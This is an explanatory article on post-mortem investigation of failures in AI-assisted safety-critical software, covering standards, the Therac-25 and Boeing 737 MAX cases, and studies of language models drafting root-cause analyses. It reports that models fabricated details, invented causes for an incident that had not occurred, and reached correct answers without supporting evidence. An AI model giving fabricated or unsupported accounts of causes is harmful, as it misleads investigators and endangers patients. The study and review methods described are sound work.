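# Post-mortem analysis of failures in AI-assisted safety-critical software, and the role of human review

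## What a post-mortem is and what kinds of failure it covers

A post-mortem, also called an incident investigation, is a structured inquiry after a failure into what happened, why, and what should change. In safety-critical software (software whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage), the inquiry may begin with a patient who received the wrong dose or a car that did not brake. Investigators work back from that event through the machine's records, the code, the tests and the decisions of the people who built and used it. AI complicates this work because a model may have written some of the code or made the decision that led to the harm. AI tools can also help with the investigation, which raises the question of how much of it people still need to do themselves.

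Software can be safety-critical even if it affects safety only indirectly. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), written for the agency's own projects, classes software as safety-critical if it does any one of five things: causes or contributes to a hazardous condition; controls or mitigates one; controls a safety-critical function; limits the damage after something hazardous has happened; or detects a potentially hazardous state, reports it and takes corrective action. By these tests, the program behind an alarm on a hospital monitor qualifies, although it doesn't act on the patient directly. Software that gives advice can qualify too. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Medical device software* (2015) requires device makers to consider harm that software might cause indirectly, for instance by giving misleading information that leads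 to the wrong treatment.

### Two kinds of AI assistance

"AI-assisted software" can mean two quite different things, and an investigator needs to know early on which of them applies.

An AI model may have written or changed the code. Suppose an engineer at an infusion pump company asks a coding assistant for the function that converts a prescribed dose into a motor speed. The engineer reads the result and accepts it, and the pump goes on sale. (This example and the next are invented.) The pump runs ordinary code and contains no AI, and the model was last involved months before the pump was used on a patient.

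An AI component may also act or advise while the software is running. For example, a hospital may install a model that reads patients' vital signs and laboratory results and warns nurses when sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looks likely. One night the model gives a low risk score to a patient who is developing sepsis. The nurse moves on to the next bed, and treatment starts six hours late. Even if people wrote all the code around the model, the investigators examine the score, how the screen presented it, and what the nurse could reasonably have concluded from it.

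The evidence investigators need depends on how AI was used. For AI-written code, it is in the version history, the engineer's instructions to the model and the record of who checked the result. For an AI component in use, investigators need to know which version of the model was running, what data it received and what it showed to the staff. A product can involve both, so it is worth asking about each separately. The ordinary software rules still apply in both cases. NASA counts "auto-generated code" as software like any other. Engineers have long used that phrase for the output of conventional code generators, but its plain wording also fits code from a language model.

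Automatic systems need not involve AI in either sense. A controller, the part of a system that senses a state and acts on it automatically, may follow a fixed formula that people worked out and programmed by hand. Engineers can still learn a good deal from failures of such systems, including some of the best-known ones, such as the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine in the 1980s.

### Fault, failure, hazard, incident and near miss

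People use these five words loosely in conversation. An invented insulin pump shows how they differ.

The pump's controller takes a glucose reading every five minutes from a sensor under the wearer's skin and sets the insulin dose to match. The specification requires the controller to ignore any reading more than fifteen minutes old. But the code that handles a lost connection contains a mistake. When the sensor reconnects, the pump stamps the last stored reading with the current time. That mistake is the *fault*, a defect in the software. Every pump of the model has it, but nobody notices for months because sensors seldom lose contact for long.

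At ten one evening, a wearer's sensor drops out when her glucose is high at 14 millimoles per litre. By midnight, when the sensor reconnects, her glucose has fallen to a healthy 6. The pump uses the old reading as if it were new and delivers a dose suited to 14. This is the *failure*, a particular occasion on which the system doesn't do what it should. A fault can exist for a product's whole life without causing a failure, or it can cause hundreds.

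The *hazard* is the delivery of more insulin than the body needs. NASA defines a hazard as "a state or a set of conditions" with the potential to cause harm, so the term applies whether or not harm follows. In this case, the hazard also existed before the fault. Too much insulin can kill, and a competent design team would have recorded that danger before writing any code. An investigator will want to see how the team planned to address it.

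The event is an *incident* if it harms someone, for example if the wearer sleeps on, her glucose falls too far and she has a seizure. It is a *near miss* if her husband hears the low-glucose alarm, wakes her and gives her fruit juice in time to prevent harm. The fault, the failure and the hazard are the same in both cases, so a near miss is worth investigating almost as thoroughly as an incident.

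The line between "incident" and "near miss" is less settled for AI than the example suggests. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether harm must have happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events in which an AI system nearly caused harm. The definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm, as does most of the European Union AI Act's definition of a "serious incident". Most categories in California's law on frontier models (the most capable ones) also require actual harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. A count of "AI incidents" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses. For medical devices and vehicles,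 it is clearer to use "incident" only for harm that happened and "near miss" for harm that someone or something prevented.

The meaning of "failure" also varies. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2026) treats a severe defect as a failure of the engineering process even when engineers catch it before release. In the terms used for the pump, that defect would be a fault that has not yet caused a failure.

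The pump's code had a wrong line that someone could find, but the sepsis model's code may not. The program can run exactly as written and still give a bad score because the training data contained too few patients of a certain kind, or because the hospital set the warning threshold too high. Investigators therefore have to look for faults in data, settings and decisions about use as well as in code.

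### What a post-mortem is not

People most often mistake debugging for a post-mortem. A programmer who debugs the pump finds the wrong time stamp, corrects it and is finished, perhaps in an afternoon. In a post-mortem, investigators also find the error, but then they ask why the tests never covered a long loss of contact, why the reviewer passed the code, and whether the company's other products share the same function. They also look at conditions outside the software, such as a sensor that drops out more often than its maker claimed. Each of these is a contributing factor, a condition that made the failure possible, more likely or worse, and correcting the code alone would leave most of them in place.

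A liability inquiry, by contrast, is meant to decide who must pay or who deserves punishment. A court or an insurer may study the same logs as the engineers, but it needs a responsible party and can stop once it has found one. People also talk differently when they may lose their jobs over the findings. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues point to earlier studies in which cultural barriers discouraged open discussion of failures, and to Google's practice of "blameless" post-mortems as one response. A blameless post-mortem leaves the question of who is responsible to other people in a separate process.

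Routine monitoring continues whether or not anything has gone wrong. Sidhu and colleagues describe incident monitoring as the systematic collection of data that lets an organisation detect an incident and gives it the context to understand the causes. Monitoring can therefore start a post-mortem and supply much of its evidence, but detecting an incident does not explain it. Automated monitors also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases.

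Anandayuvaraj and colleagues studied how organisations learn from failure in practice by interviewing ten software engineers at a national space research centre and five from other organisations where failures can be catastrophic. According to the interviews, this learning was informal and ad hoc, and the same failures kept recurring. Engineers were short of time, colleagues left and took their knowledge with them, and documentation was scattered. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, and two of the ten engineers at the space centre co-wrote the study. The findings are still a reason not to assume that an organisation with a written procedure follows it.

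### Review before release and review after an incident

The term "human review" also covers two activities. Pre-release review is a person's check of code or a model before it goes into use. One established form is the software peer review, which NASA defines as an examination of a software product to find anomalies, including errors and departures from standards. Post-incident review takes place after a failure, when people examine the evidence and the analysis of that evidence.

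A pre-release reviewer of the pump's code has to imagine what might go wrong in thousands of mostly correct lines, while a post-incident reviewer knows that something did go wrong, roughly when, and to whom. That knowledge narrows the search, but once the wrong time stamp is known, it looks obvious, and the post-incident reviewer can easily be unfair to the person who missed it. The post-incident review should also cover the pre-release review itself, including how long the reviewer had and what information came with the code. This can matter a great deal with AI-written code, since the pre-release reviewer may have been the only person who ever read the faulty function.

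Software still needs review after a failure, even if it was reviewed well before release. Sidhu and colleagues observe that AI systems in real use can fail in ways that earlier assessments could not anticipate, for example because of attacks or unplanned uses.

### The steps of an investigation

An investigation usually has six steps. People first make the system safe to prevent further harm. They report the failure to those who need to know, including a regulator where the law requires it, and preserve the evidence before anyone overwrites or repairs it. They then establish the causes, correct them, and test the correction. The order can vary, and the early steps often overlap.

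The IEC's standard contains a similar sequence for problems in medical software: report, investigate, advise the relevant parties, make changes under formal control, keep records, and verify that the problem is resolved. It also includes looking for trends across many reports, which no single investigation can reveal. Testing the correction matters because a hurried repair can itself cause an incident. The IEC notes that many incidents in the field are related to service or maintenance, including inappropriate software updates.

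### The engineering standards and traceability

Four standards come up repeatedly in investigations of this kind.

- IEC 62304, the medical software standard already mentioned, sets out the processes by which a manufacturer develops and maintains the software in a medical device, or software that is itself a device.
- ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices as a whole, and IEC 62304 relies on it for most of its own treatment of risk.
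- DO-178C covers airborne software; Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* names its publishers as RTCA, an American aviation standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE.
- ISO 26262 covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles and devotes one of its parts to software.

In medicine and aviation, the amount of work required depends on how bad a failure could be. *Medical Device Software as a Subsystem of an Overall Medical Device* (McCaffery, Lepmets and Clarke) describes the three software classes in the original version of IEC 62304. A failure in Class A software can injure nobody, one in Class B can cause a non-serious injury, and one in Class C can cause serious injury or death. Since a 2015 amendment, manufacturers also consider safeguards outside the software when assigning a class. Airborne software has its own levels, A to E. *AC 20-115D* (2017), an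 advisory circular from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, tells applicants to satisfy every DO-178C objective for their software's level.

Traceability is the most useful feature these standards share for an investigator. It is a set of recorded links from each requirement to whatever fulfils it. DO-178C requires links from the high-level requirements through the detailed ones to the source code, and also to the tests and their results, and an engineer must be able to follow them in both directions. IEC 62304 puts more weight on links between system requirements, software requirements, tests and risk control measures, and between each problem report and the change it led to. ISO 14971 links each hazard to the measures against it, and ISO 26262 links safety requirements to the design and its verification. NASA asks for two-way links between software requirements and system hazards.

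For the insulin pump, an investigator would start from the hazard, too much insulin, and look for the requirement that guards against it, which is to ignore readings more than fifteen minutes old. The investigator would then follow the links from that requirement to the function that checks a reading's age, and to the tests of that function. If the requirement is missing, the designers overlooked the danger. If the requirement is there but no test covers a reconnecting sensor, the weakness is in the testing. Tracing the links back from the faulty function to the requirements shows what else depends on that function and may fail too.

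All this assumes that the links are accurate. A table filled in at the end of a project to satisfy an auditor is weaker evidence than one the engineers updated as they worked. In trial assessments of device companies, McCaffery and colleagues found that firms that built both the device and its software managed the links between them well, perhaps because the engineers worked closely together.

Links from code to requirements matter more when an AI wrote the code. An investigator can ask a programmer what a line was for, and the programmer may remember. A coding model usually has no record of writing the line, and any explanation it generates later is new text rather than a recollection. Unless the engineer kept the instructions given to the model, the link to the requirement may be the best evidence of what the line was supposed to do.

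## Why people still investigate, and how far AI tools can do it

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine had almost none of the documentation that traceability depends on. One programmer at Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) wrote its software over several years and left the company in 1986, while the accidents were still happening. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. Eleven machines went into use, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and three of them died from the radiation or its complications.

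### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing the beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when something was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. The analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justification.

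The second overdose happened in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators of this machine often did, and repeated this until the machine shut down. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation), when a typical single treatment is about 200. AECL could not reproduce the failure. Its engineers suspected a brief fault in one of the microswitches that reported the turntable's position, and while investigating they found and corrected some design weaknesses. The company then told hospitals that the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a hundred thousand times. Yet in its final report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, it admitted that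 it could only suspect the cause.

That claim affected the next inquiry. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff considered her chemotherapy as a cause and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wire pattern with the burn. They also asked AECL, which replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the damage. The staff recorded the cause as unknown. Leveson and Turner quote the hospital's physicist, who later wrote that the staff had not believed she had received an overdose because of the claimed improvement in safety.

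In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, then corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine stopped and displayed an underdose and the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. She pressed the key to proceed. She could not tell that her patient was already trying to get off the table, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without seeing Malfunction 54 and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made and corrected the same mistake, and another patient received a fatal overdose.

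This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service at once and went through the events with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort they reproduced Malfunction 54, which depended on how fast she typed. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software detected changes only during the first part of that time. If the operator finished a correction within the eight seconds, one routine moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. An AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the error, and he succeeded only after Hager explained that he had to type quickly.

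AECL told hospitals to disable the cursor key that operators used for such corrections and began a long exchange with the FDA about permanent changes. In January 1987, before those changes were in place, a second patient in Yakima received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. A different bug caused this overdose. As Leveson and Turner explain, the software checked the turntable's position only if a certain variable was not zero. The program added one to the variable each time it ran a set-up routine, but the variable could not hold a number above 255, so it went back to zero on every 256th run. The operator happened to press "set" at one of those moments, so the software skipped the check and turned on the beam while the turntable was still in the position for aligning the patient.

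Disabling the cursor key had removed the danger that Hager found, but not this one. According to AECL's quality assurance manager, the full set of changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the accident. They included a new circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. Such a circuit protects patients from bugs that nobody has found yet, and as Leveson and Turner wrote, "There is always another software bug." Nobody has established which errors caused the first three overdoses.

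### The case for human investigators

The Therac-25 accidents show that people can investigate failures badly. Engineers at AECL blamed a microswitch without adequate evidence and told two hospitals that an overdose was impossible. A case for human investigation therefore has to identify something that people contribute and tools cannot. Four such claims are common, and each has a serious objection.

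One claim is that tools check code against a specification, which may be wrong. Leveson and Turner thought the Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. They wrote in 1993 that most computer-related accidents came from errors in the requirements, such as a situation that nobody had considered. If the designers of the insulin pump in the previous section had never thought about old glucose readings, code that used an old reading would satisfy every requirement and pass every check, and the pump would still deliver too much insulin.

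Conventional tools check code against its specification, but a language model can also be used to find faults in the specification itself. If an engineer asks what might go wrong when a sensor reconnects, a good model may well mention old readings. People also wrote the faulty specifications. The usual claim that only people can find such faults is therefore wrong, but someone still has to compare the specification with what patients, operators and machines really do, because a model has only the information that somebody has recorded about this.

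Much of the evidence lies in people's memories and working habits. Hager needed the operator's account, and he also had to practise until he could type as fast as she did. Later, at the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class started and then ran normally for months. He worked out that beginners edited the settings in unusual ways and triggered the same bug that had injured patients in Tyler, but the Therac-20's hardware had kept the beam off each time. Someone reading only the fuse records would have concluded that the machine was unreliable.

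*Beyond the report* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2026) found gaps of this kind in incident reports from a British maternity service. Two AI tools sorted 400 reports into themes. The most common were discrepancies in documentation, in 29% of the reports, followed by communication and the logistics of transfers, each in 26%. The researchers then interviewed 14 clinicians, partly about matters that hardly appeared in the reports. They learned that staff under-reported near misses and colleagues' conduct, and that fear of the consequences, complicated forms and a lack of feedback discouraged reporting. The 14 clinicians had volunteered and all worked in one hospital, so the findings may not apply elsewhere. But any tool that works from reports will miss what staff leave out of them.

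Hospitals and manufacturers could reduce the need for human investigators by keeping more detailed records. A timestamped log of every keystroke would have shown how quickly the Tyler operator typed, and a computer could have compared thousands of sessions to find the pattern. But an engineer who designs a log has to guess in advance what will matter, and nobody at AECL had guessed that typing speed would. An AI system might also conduct interviews, and some people may admit things to a machine that they would hide from a manager. Staff would still have to trust whoever asks the questions and decides what happens to the answers. The case for human investigators is stronger here than in the argument about specifications, though better records will weaken it.

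An AI checker may also have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code. The classic evidence comes from an experiment with human programmers that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without consulting one another, and the researchers ran every program on a million test inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

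Language models show a similar tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Some agreement on multiple-choice questions is chance, and answering them is not much like investigating an accident. Still, treating a second model's approval as an independent opinion would be unwise.

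Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to combine different kinds of check, such as a person who knows the ward, a conventional program that tests every possible input to a small function, and a language model that did not write the code. It is not a reason to prefer a person as such, because the programmers in the experiment were human, and two engineers with the same training can miss the same thing. People and models probably differ more in their mistakes than two models do, but that is a guess until someone measures it on real incidents.

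Finally, someone must have the authority to decide what risk is acceptable. In February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. It allowed an exception, with extreme caution, for a patient whose need for treatment outweighed the danger. The agency admitted in an internal memo that it could not find every way the software might fail. Testing could not have settled the matter, because the FDA had to weigh an unknown risk of overdose against a cancer patient's need for treatment. Even under ISO 14971, the risk management standard, manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

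The person who makes the final decision needs to understand the evidence well enough to reject a bad explanation, and that usually requires taking some part in the investigation. The arguments above concern only that decision, so in principle an AI system could carry out the whole investigation and an official could sign the result. In practice, an official who cannot judge the analysis has little real authority over it. The Yakima staff had the power to stop using their machine in December 1985, but they relied on a number that they could not check.

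These arguments support human access to the workplace, different kinds of checks, and a decision-maker who understands the evidence. They do not require a person to read every line of a log or write the first draft of the analysis. Experiments are needed to determine whether AI can do that work well.

### Language models as analysts of incident reports

Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, tested language models on incidents in radiotherapy, the field in which the Therac-25 accidents occurred. They used 19 published cases from an American system for reporting radiotherapy errors and near misses. Each case described the background and the event, and a national panel of experts in medical physics and patient safety had added the causes, lessons and recommended actions. The researchers gave each model only the description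 and asked it to write the rest.

The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, and xAI's Grok 3. The instructions followed professional guidance on root cause analysis, a family of methods for tracing an event back to the conditions that produced it. Each model had to set out the sequence of events, work through repeated "why" questions, link conditions to effects, and state the root causes and contributing factors. Five certified medical physicists judged the results, with two independently scoring each output without knowing which model had produced it. The two discussed their scores if they differed widely.

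The physicists measured *precision*, the share of the model's points that matched something in the panel's report, and *recall*, which is meant to show how much of the panel's report the model covered. The panel's reports did not list every possible cause, so the physicists also judged what share of the model's points were correct, whether or not the panel had mentioned them. They marked an output for fabrication if it contained any invented, irrelevant or inaccurate information that the account did not support.

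| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Share of points that experts judged correct | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Outputs with fabricated content | 11% | 32% | 29% | 61% |
| Overall rating out of 5 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 4.26 | 3.76 |

The differences in precision and recall were small enough to be chance, but those in correctness and fabrication were too large. OpenAI's two models had very different rates of fabrication, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another, even from the same company.

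Experts accepted 92% of Gemini's points, although only 70% matched the panel's report. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models found real causes that the panel had left out. That may be right, but general statements such as "communication between teams was inadequate" fit almost any hospital incident, and a reviewer can easily agree with them. The recall figures may also be too high. By the published definition, recall is the number of the model's matching points divided by the number of causes in the panel's report, so two points about the same cause could count twice.

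The fabrications were mostly minor. Wang and colleagues describe them as explanatory details that the account did not support, and say they rarely changed the recommended actions. This is only an impression, because they did not grade severity. The physicists did not always agree on what counted as a fabrication. Two reviewers gave the same verdict 79% of the time, and they gave identical scores on the five-point scales only about half the time or less.

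One case shows a weakness in the scoring. One of the four models failed every measure because it produced no root cause analysis, despite firm instructions to write one. When experts reviewed the case again, they confirmed that there had been no failure or harm, only a routine alert during daily imaging. The other three models had given causes for an incident that had not happened. A team that uses such a tool should therefore check whether anything went wrong before asking the tool for causes.

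The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, which may fabricate less. But the task was easier than a real investigation, because all four received a finished account that people had gathered and edited. In the Tyler case, a comparable account would have said that the operator corrected her entry within eight seconds and that the turntable and the beam settings then did not match. Establishing those facts was most of the investigation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the accounts may contain clues to the causes, that published cases are cleaner than ordinary reports, and that the cases may have been in the models' training data. They also tried two private cases from their own hospital and considered the results satisfactory, but had no expert analysis to compare them with. They ran each model at its default settings and did not test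 how much its answers varied between runs.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that language models from 2025 could turn a good account of an incident into a useful draft, though the draft often needed correction. Wang and colleagues also conclude that human-led analysis is irreplaceable, because a language model cannot inspect a workflow or take part in a team's discussion. The experiment did not test this conclusion, because it had no group of human investigators working from the same accounts and no group of people working with a model's help.

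### Language models and raw evidence from software outages

Research on software outages uses evidence closer to what investigators start with. When an online service fails, engineers search its telemetry, which consists of the logs, measurements and request traces it recorded while running. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) tests whether a model can find the root causes of 335 failures in three business systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. The model earns a point only if every element of its answer is right, according to LLM Stats, a website that collects test results.

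In January 2025, the best result on Microsoft's list was 11.34%, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet using software that let it write and run programs to search the data. LLM Stats now lists 34.9% for the later Claude Opus 4.6, but that figure is self-reported and unverified. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that even strong models succeed in well under half of cases on a related task.

Scores are higher on a newer test, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, in which a model examines a snapshot of a failed system and has to name the components that contributed to the failure. A model scores well by naming all of those components and no others. Artificial Analysis reported a best score of 47% at launch, from Claude Opus 4.7. By late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, ahead of Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra took the fewest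 steps per task but was not among the top three.

The scores are rising quickly, so the case for human investigators should not rest on the weakness of current models. The kinds of mistake the models make may be more informative than their scores. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) examined the program that Microsoft supplied with OpenRCA, in which a language model directs the search. The program often failed to look at all the files and tended to choose the first anomaly it found. AECL's engineers made much the same mistake with the microswitch. The program's mistakes might come from a poor search procedure, which better instructions could improve, or from a lack of knowledge about which patterns point to which fault, which instructions alone may not supply.

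A correct answer can also have poor reasoning behind it. *DataTrace* cites a second version of OpenRCA in which the steps were checked as well as the final answer, and a large share of the correct answers lacked proper support in the evidence. It also cites a study of AI systems that repair code, in which between 0.5% and 23.2% of the repairs that passed their tests, depending on the model, came from chaotic or unverified work. A lucky guess is dangerous in an accident investigation because the team may correct the right component for the wrong reason and leave the same weakness in other products.

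Some researchers give the model less to do. *EviRCA* (2026) describes free exploration of raw telemetry as costly and unstable. It proposes that a conventional program extract the evidence first and that the model reason only about that evidence. This makes the process easier to check, because the extraction gives the same result every time, but the model never sees anything the program left out.

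A company choosing such a tool should also look beyond its overall score. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) audited three families of tests covering 11 subsystems. They warn that a combined score can hide which method works best on a particular subsystem. A hospital that wants help with its infusion pumps, for example, would need to test the tool on infusion pump failures.

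Even a model that scored perfectly on these tests would have done only part of a post-mortem. It has to identify which component failed, which the test makers already know, but it does not have to find out why a reviewer passed the code or why nurses had stopped paying attention to an alarm. A tool that is right about half the time can still be useful in the technical search if the team treats its answer as a lead and tests it. AECL, by contrast, treated its microswitch theory as a finding, and patients continued to receive overdoses.

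### Checking an AI-drafted analysis

Wang and colleagues insist that when a language model drafts a post-mortem, qualified people check every cause and recommendation before anyone acts on them. But an instruction to "review the draft" gives a busy person little help. The four-step procedure below responds to the errors described above. None of these studies tested it as a whole, so a team that adopts it should record how well it works.

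Reviewers should read the evidence before they open the draft, and write a short, dated timeline of their own that includes the questions they cannot yet answer. This is meant to limit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A fluent explanation can also make the outcome look inevitable, which adds to the ordinary effect of hindsight. Any disagreement between the reviewer's timeline and the draft gives the team something to investigate. If there is too much evidence for one person to read, several people can divide it, or each can read a sample that includes the minutes around the event.

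Next, the team should trace every causal claim to a record. It helps to break the draft into single statements. For the insulin pump, a draft might say "The wearer slept through the alarm because the volume was low," which makes three claims: that the alarm sounded, that she slept through it, and that the volume was the reason. The device's log may confirm that the alarm sounded, and her husband may confirm that she was asleep. If nobody recorded the volume setting, the last claim is a guess, and the report should label it as one or leave it out. The reviewer should read the log entry or interview notes rather than rely on the draft's summary, because a model can cite a real source that does not support the statement.

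Records can be wrong too. During the Therac-25 corrections, AECL sent the FDA test results meant to show that the editing bug was gone. An FDA reviewer read the table and saw that its numbers showed the bug was still there. AECL said that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and promised to repeat the test. Someone who only checked that a test report existed would have missed this. For the most important claims, the team should look for a second source that does not depend on the first.

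Reviewers should then look for causes that the draft omits, which is harder than checking the ones it includes. Gemini's recall of 0.80 in Wang and colleagues' study suggests that even the best draft left out about a fifth of what the expert panel had found, despite being based on a tidy account. Reviewers can check what the draft includes about the software, equipment, training, staffing, working conditions and earlier warnings. They should also ask people who were present what they would add. Another useful check is to suppose that the team has corrected every cause in the draft and ask how the same harm could still happen. At Tyler, this would have pointed to the missing hardware safeguards. Recommendations need the same scrutiny, and human reports are not a safe model for them because human investigators often propose weak measures such as more training.

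The last step is to test whether the reviewers notice mistakes. The investigation leader can put deliberate errors into a copy of the draft, such as a wrong time, a cause with no evidence behind it, or a reference to the wrong log entry. The leader can also delete a well-supported cause to test whether reviewers notice omissions. Reviewers should know that the organisation does this occasionally, but not which drafts contain planted errors. The leader keeps a list of the planted errors and removes them all before the draft goes any further.

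Software testers have long used this method, called error seeding, to estimate how many faults remain in a program. Suppose the leader plants 10 errors, and the reviewers find 8 of them along with 12 genuine mistakes. If they also caught 80% of the genuine mistakes, the draft contained about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15, and about 3 remain. The estimate is rough, because 10 is a small number and a planted error may be easier to spot than a real one. If the reviewers find only 3 of the 10, the leader has good reason to give them more time or bring in other reviewers before anyone relies on the analysis.

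## Making the system safe and reporting the failure

A careful analysis can take weeks or months, and the system may fail again in the meantime. Someone therefore has to decide before the search for causes begins whether to keep the system running, restrict its use, go back to an earlier version, or withdraw it. That person often knows little more than what happened and how serious the consequences were.

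### Choosing what to do with the system

Withdrawal makes most sense when the next failure could kill someone, nobody yet understands the cause, and people have something else to use. The alternative matters because a device such as a ventilator or an insulin pump keeps its user alive, and taking it away can do more harm than the fault. The *Medical Device Incident Investigation (MDII) Guidebook*, a guide for American veterans' hospitals from the American College of Clinical Engineering's website, puts patient care ahead of collecting evidence. The response team finds a spare device if the patient needs one, and keeps the suspect device out of use until qualified staff have tested it. A manufacturer that withdraws a whole model has a harder problem, because thousands of people may need a replacement on the same day.

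Restricting the system's use keeps most of the benefit if the team knows which use is dangerous. Suppose the insulin pump from the first section gives a wrong dose only when its sensor reconnects after a long gap. The company could tell wearers to switch off automatic dosing after a gap until a fresh reading arrives. But a restriction protects people only from the failure the team has already found. When AECL disabled the cursor key on the Therac-25, the second bug was still there. Many restrictions also depend on people remembering an instruction when they are under pressure or tired.

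Going back to an earlier version works best if the trouble began with an update and the earlier version had a long, clean record. Someone should first check what the update corrected, since reverting may bring back an old fault or security hole. Reverting can be difficult with an AI component. The supplier may no longer offer the earlier model, or the hospital may have since changed its laboratory equipment, so that the model would receive data unlike any it handled before. With AI-written code, newer functions may depend on the code the team wants to remove.

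Sometimes it is best to keep the system running, either because an independent safeguard reliably catches the failure or because every alternative is worse. Whoever decides this should write down the reasons and set a date to reconsider. Otherwise it is hard to tell later whether anyone made a decision.

### Estimating expected harm

A rough estimate helps to compare the options. The basic calculation is:

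expected harm = failure rate × exposure × chance that the safeguards fail × severity

Suppose that 20,000 people wear the insulin pump and the company needs 14 days to correct the software. (These figures, and those below, are invented.) That is 20,000 × 14 = 280,000 pump-days of exposure. If the logs contain one wrong dose per 10,000 pump-days, the company should expect 28 wrong doses before the correction is ready. If alarms and family members catch nine in ten of them, about three people will have a seizure or another serious episode.

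Withdrawing the pumps would prevent those three episodes, but the wearers would have to inject insulin by hand. If that change causes one extra serious episode in every 40,000 days of use, the company should expect seven. Telling wearers to switch off automatic dosing after a gap would leave fewer than one of the original three, if three in four follow the instruction. On these figures, this restriction is the best choice.

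In this example every episode is about equally severe. When outcomes range from a bruise to a death, the team should estimate each kind separately, because a single total can hide a small chance of many deaths. The inputs are also uncertain, since after a first failure the team may have only one event from which to judge the rate. It should therefore repeat the calculation with pessimistic values and see whether the best choice changes, as it would have for the Boeing 737 MAX.

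### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled in some situations. Boeing added a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air seemed too steep. MCAS followed programmed rules and used no AI. It relied on a single sensor to measure that angle, so one bad sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

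On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The most detailed account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which harshly criticizes Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but its main figures come from the FAA's own risk analysis.

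The FAA kept the aircraft in service. On 7 November it issued an airworthiness directive, a binding safety order, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal. The directive reminded pilots what to do if the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, moved when it should not. Meanwhile, Boeing worked on a software fix. The directive was a form of restriction that depended entirely on the pilots' response.

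On 3 December the FAA estimated that if pilots followed the directive but Boeing never corrected MCAS, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The House committee gives that life as 30 years, while Good Morning America gives about 45. The FAA expected a correction by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reported that the agency later said it had used the analysis to validate its earlier decision to issue the directive.

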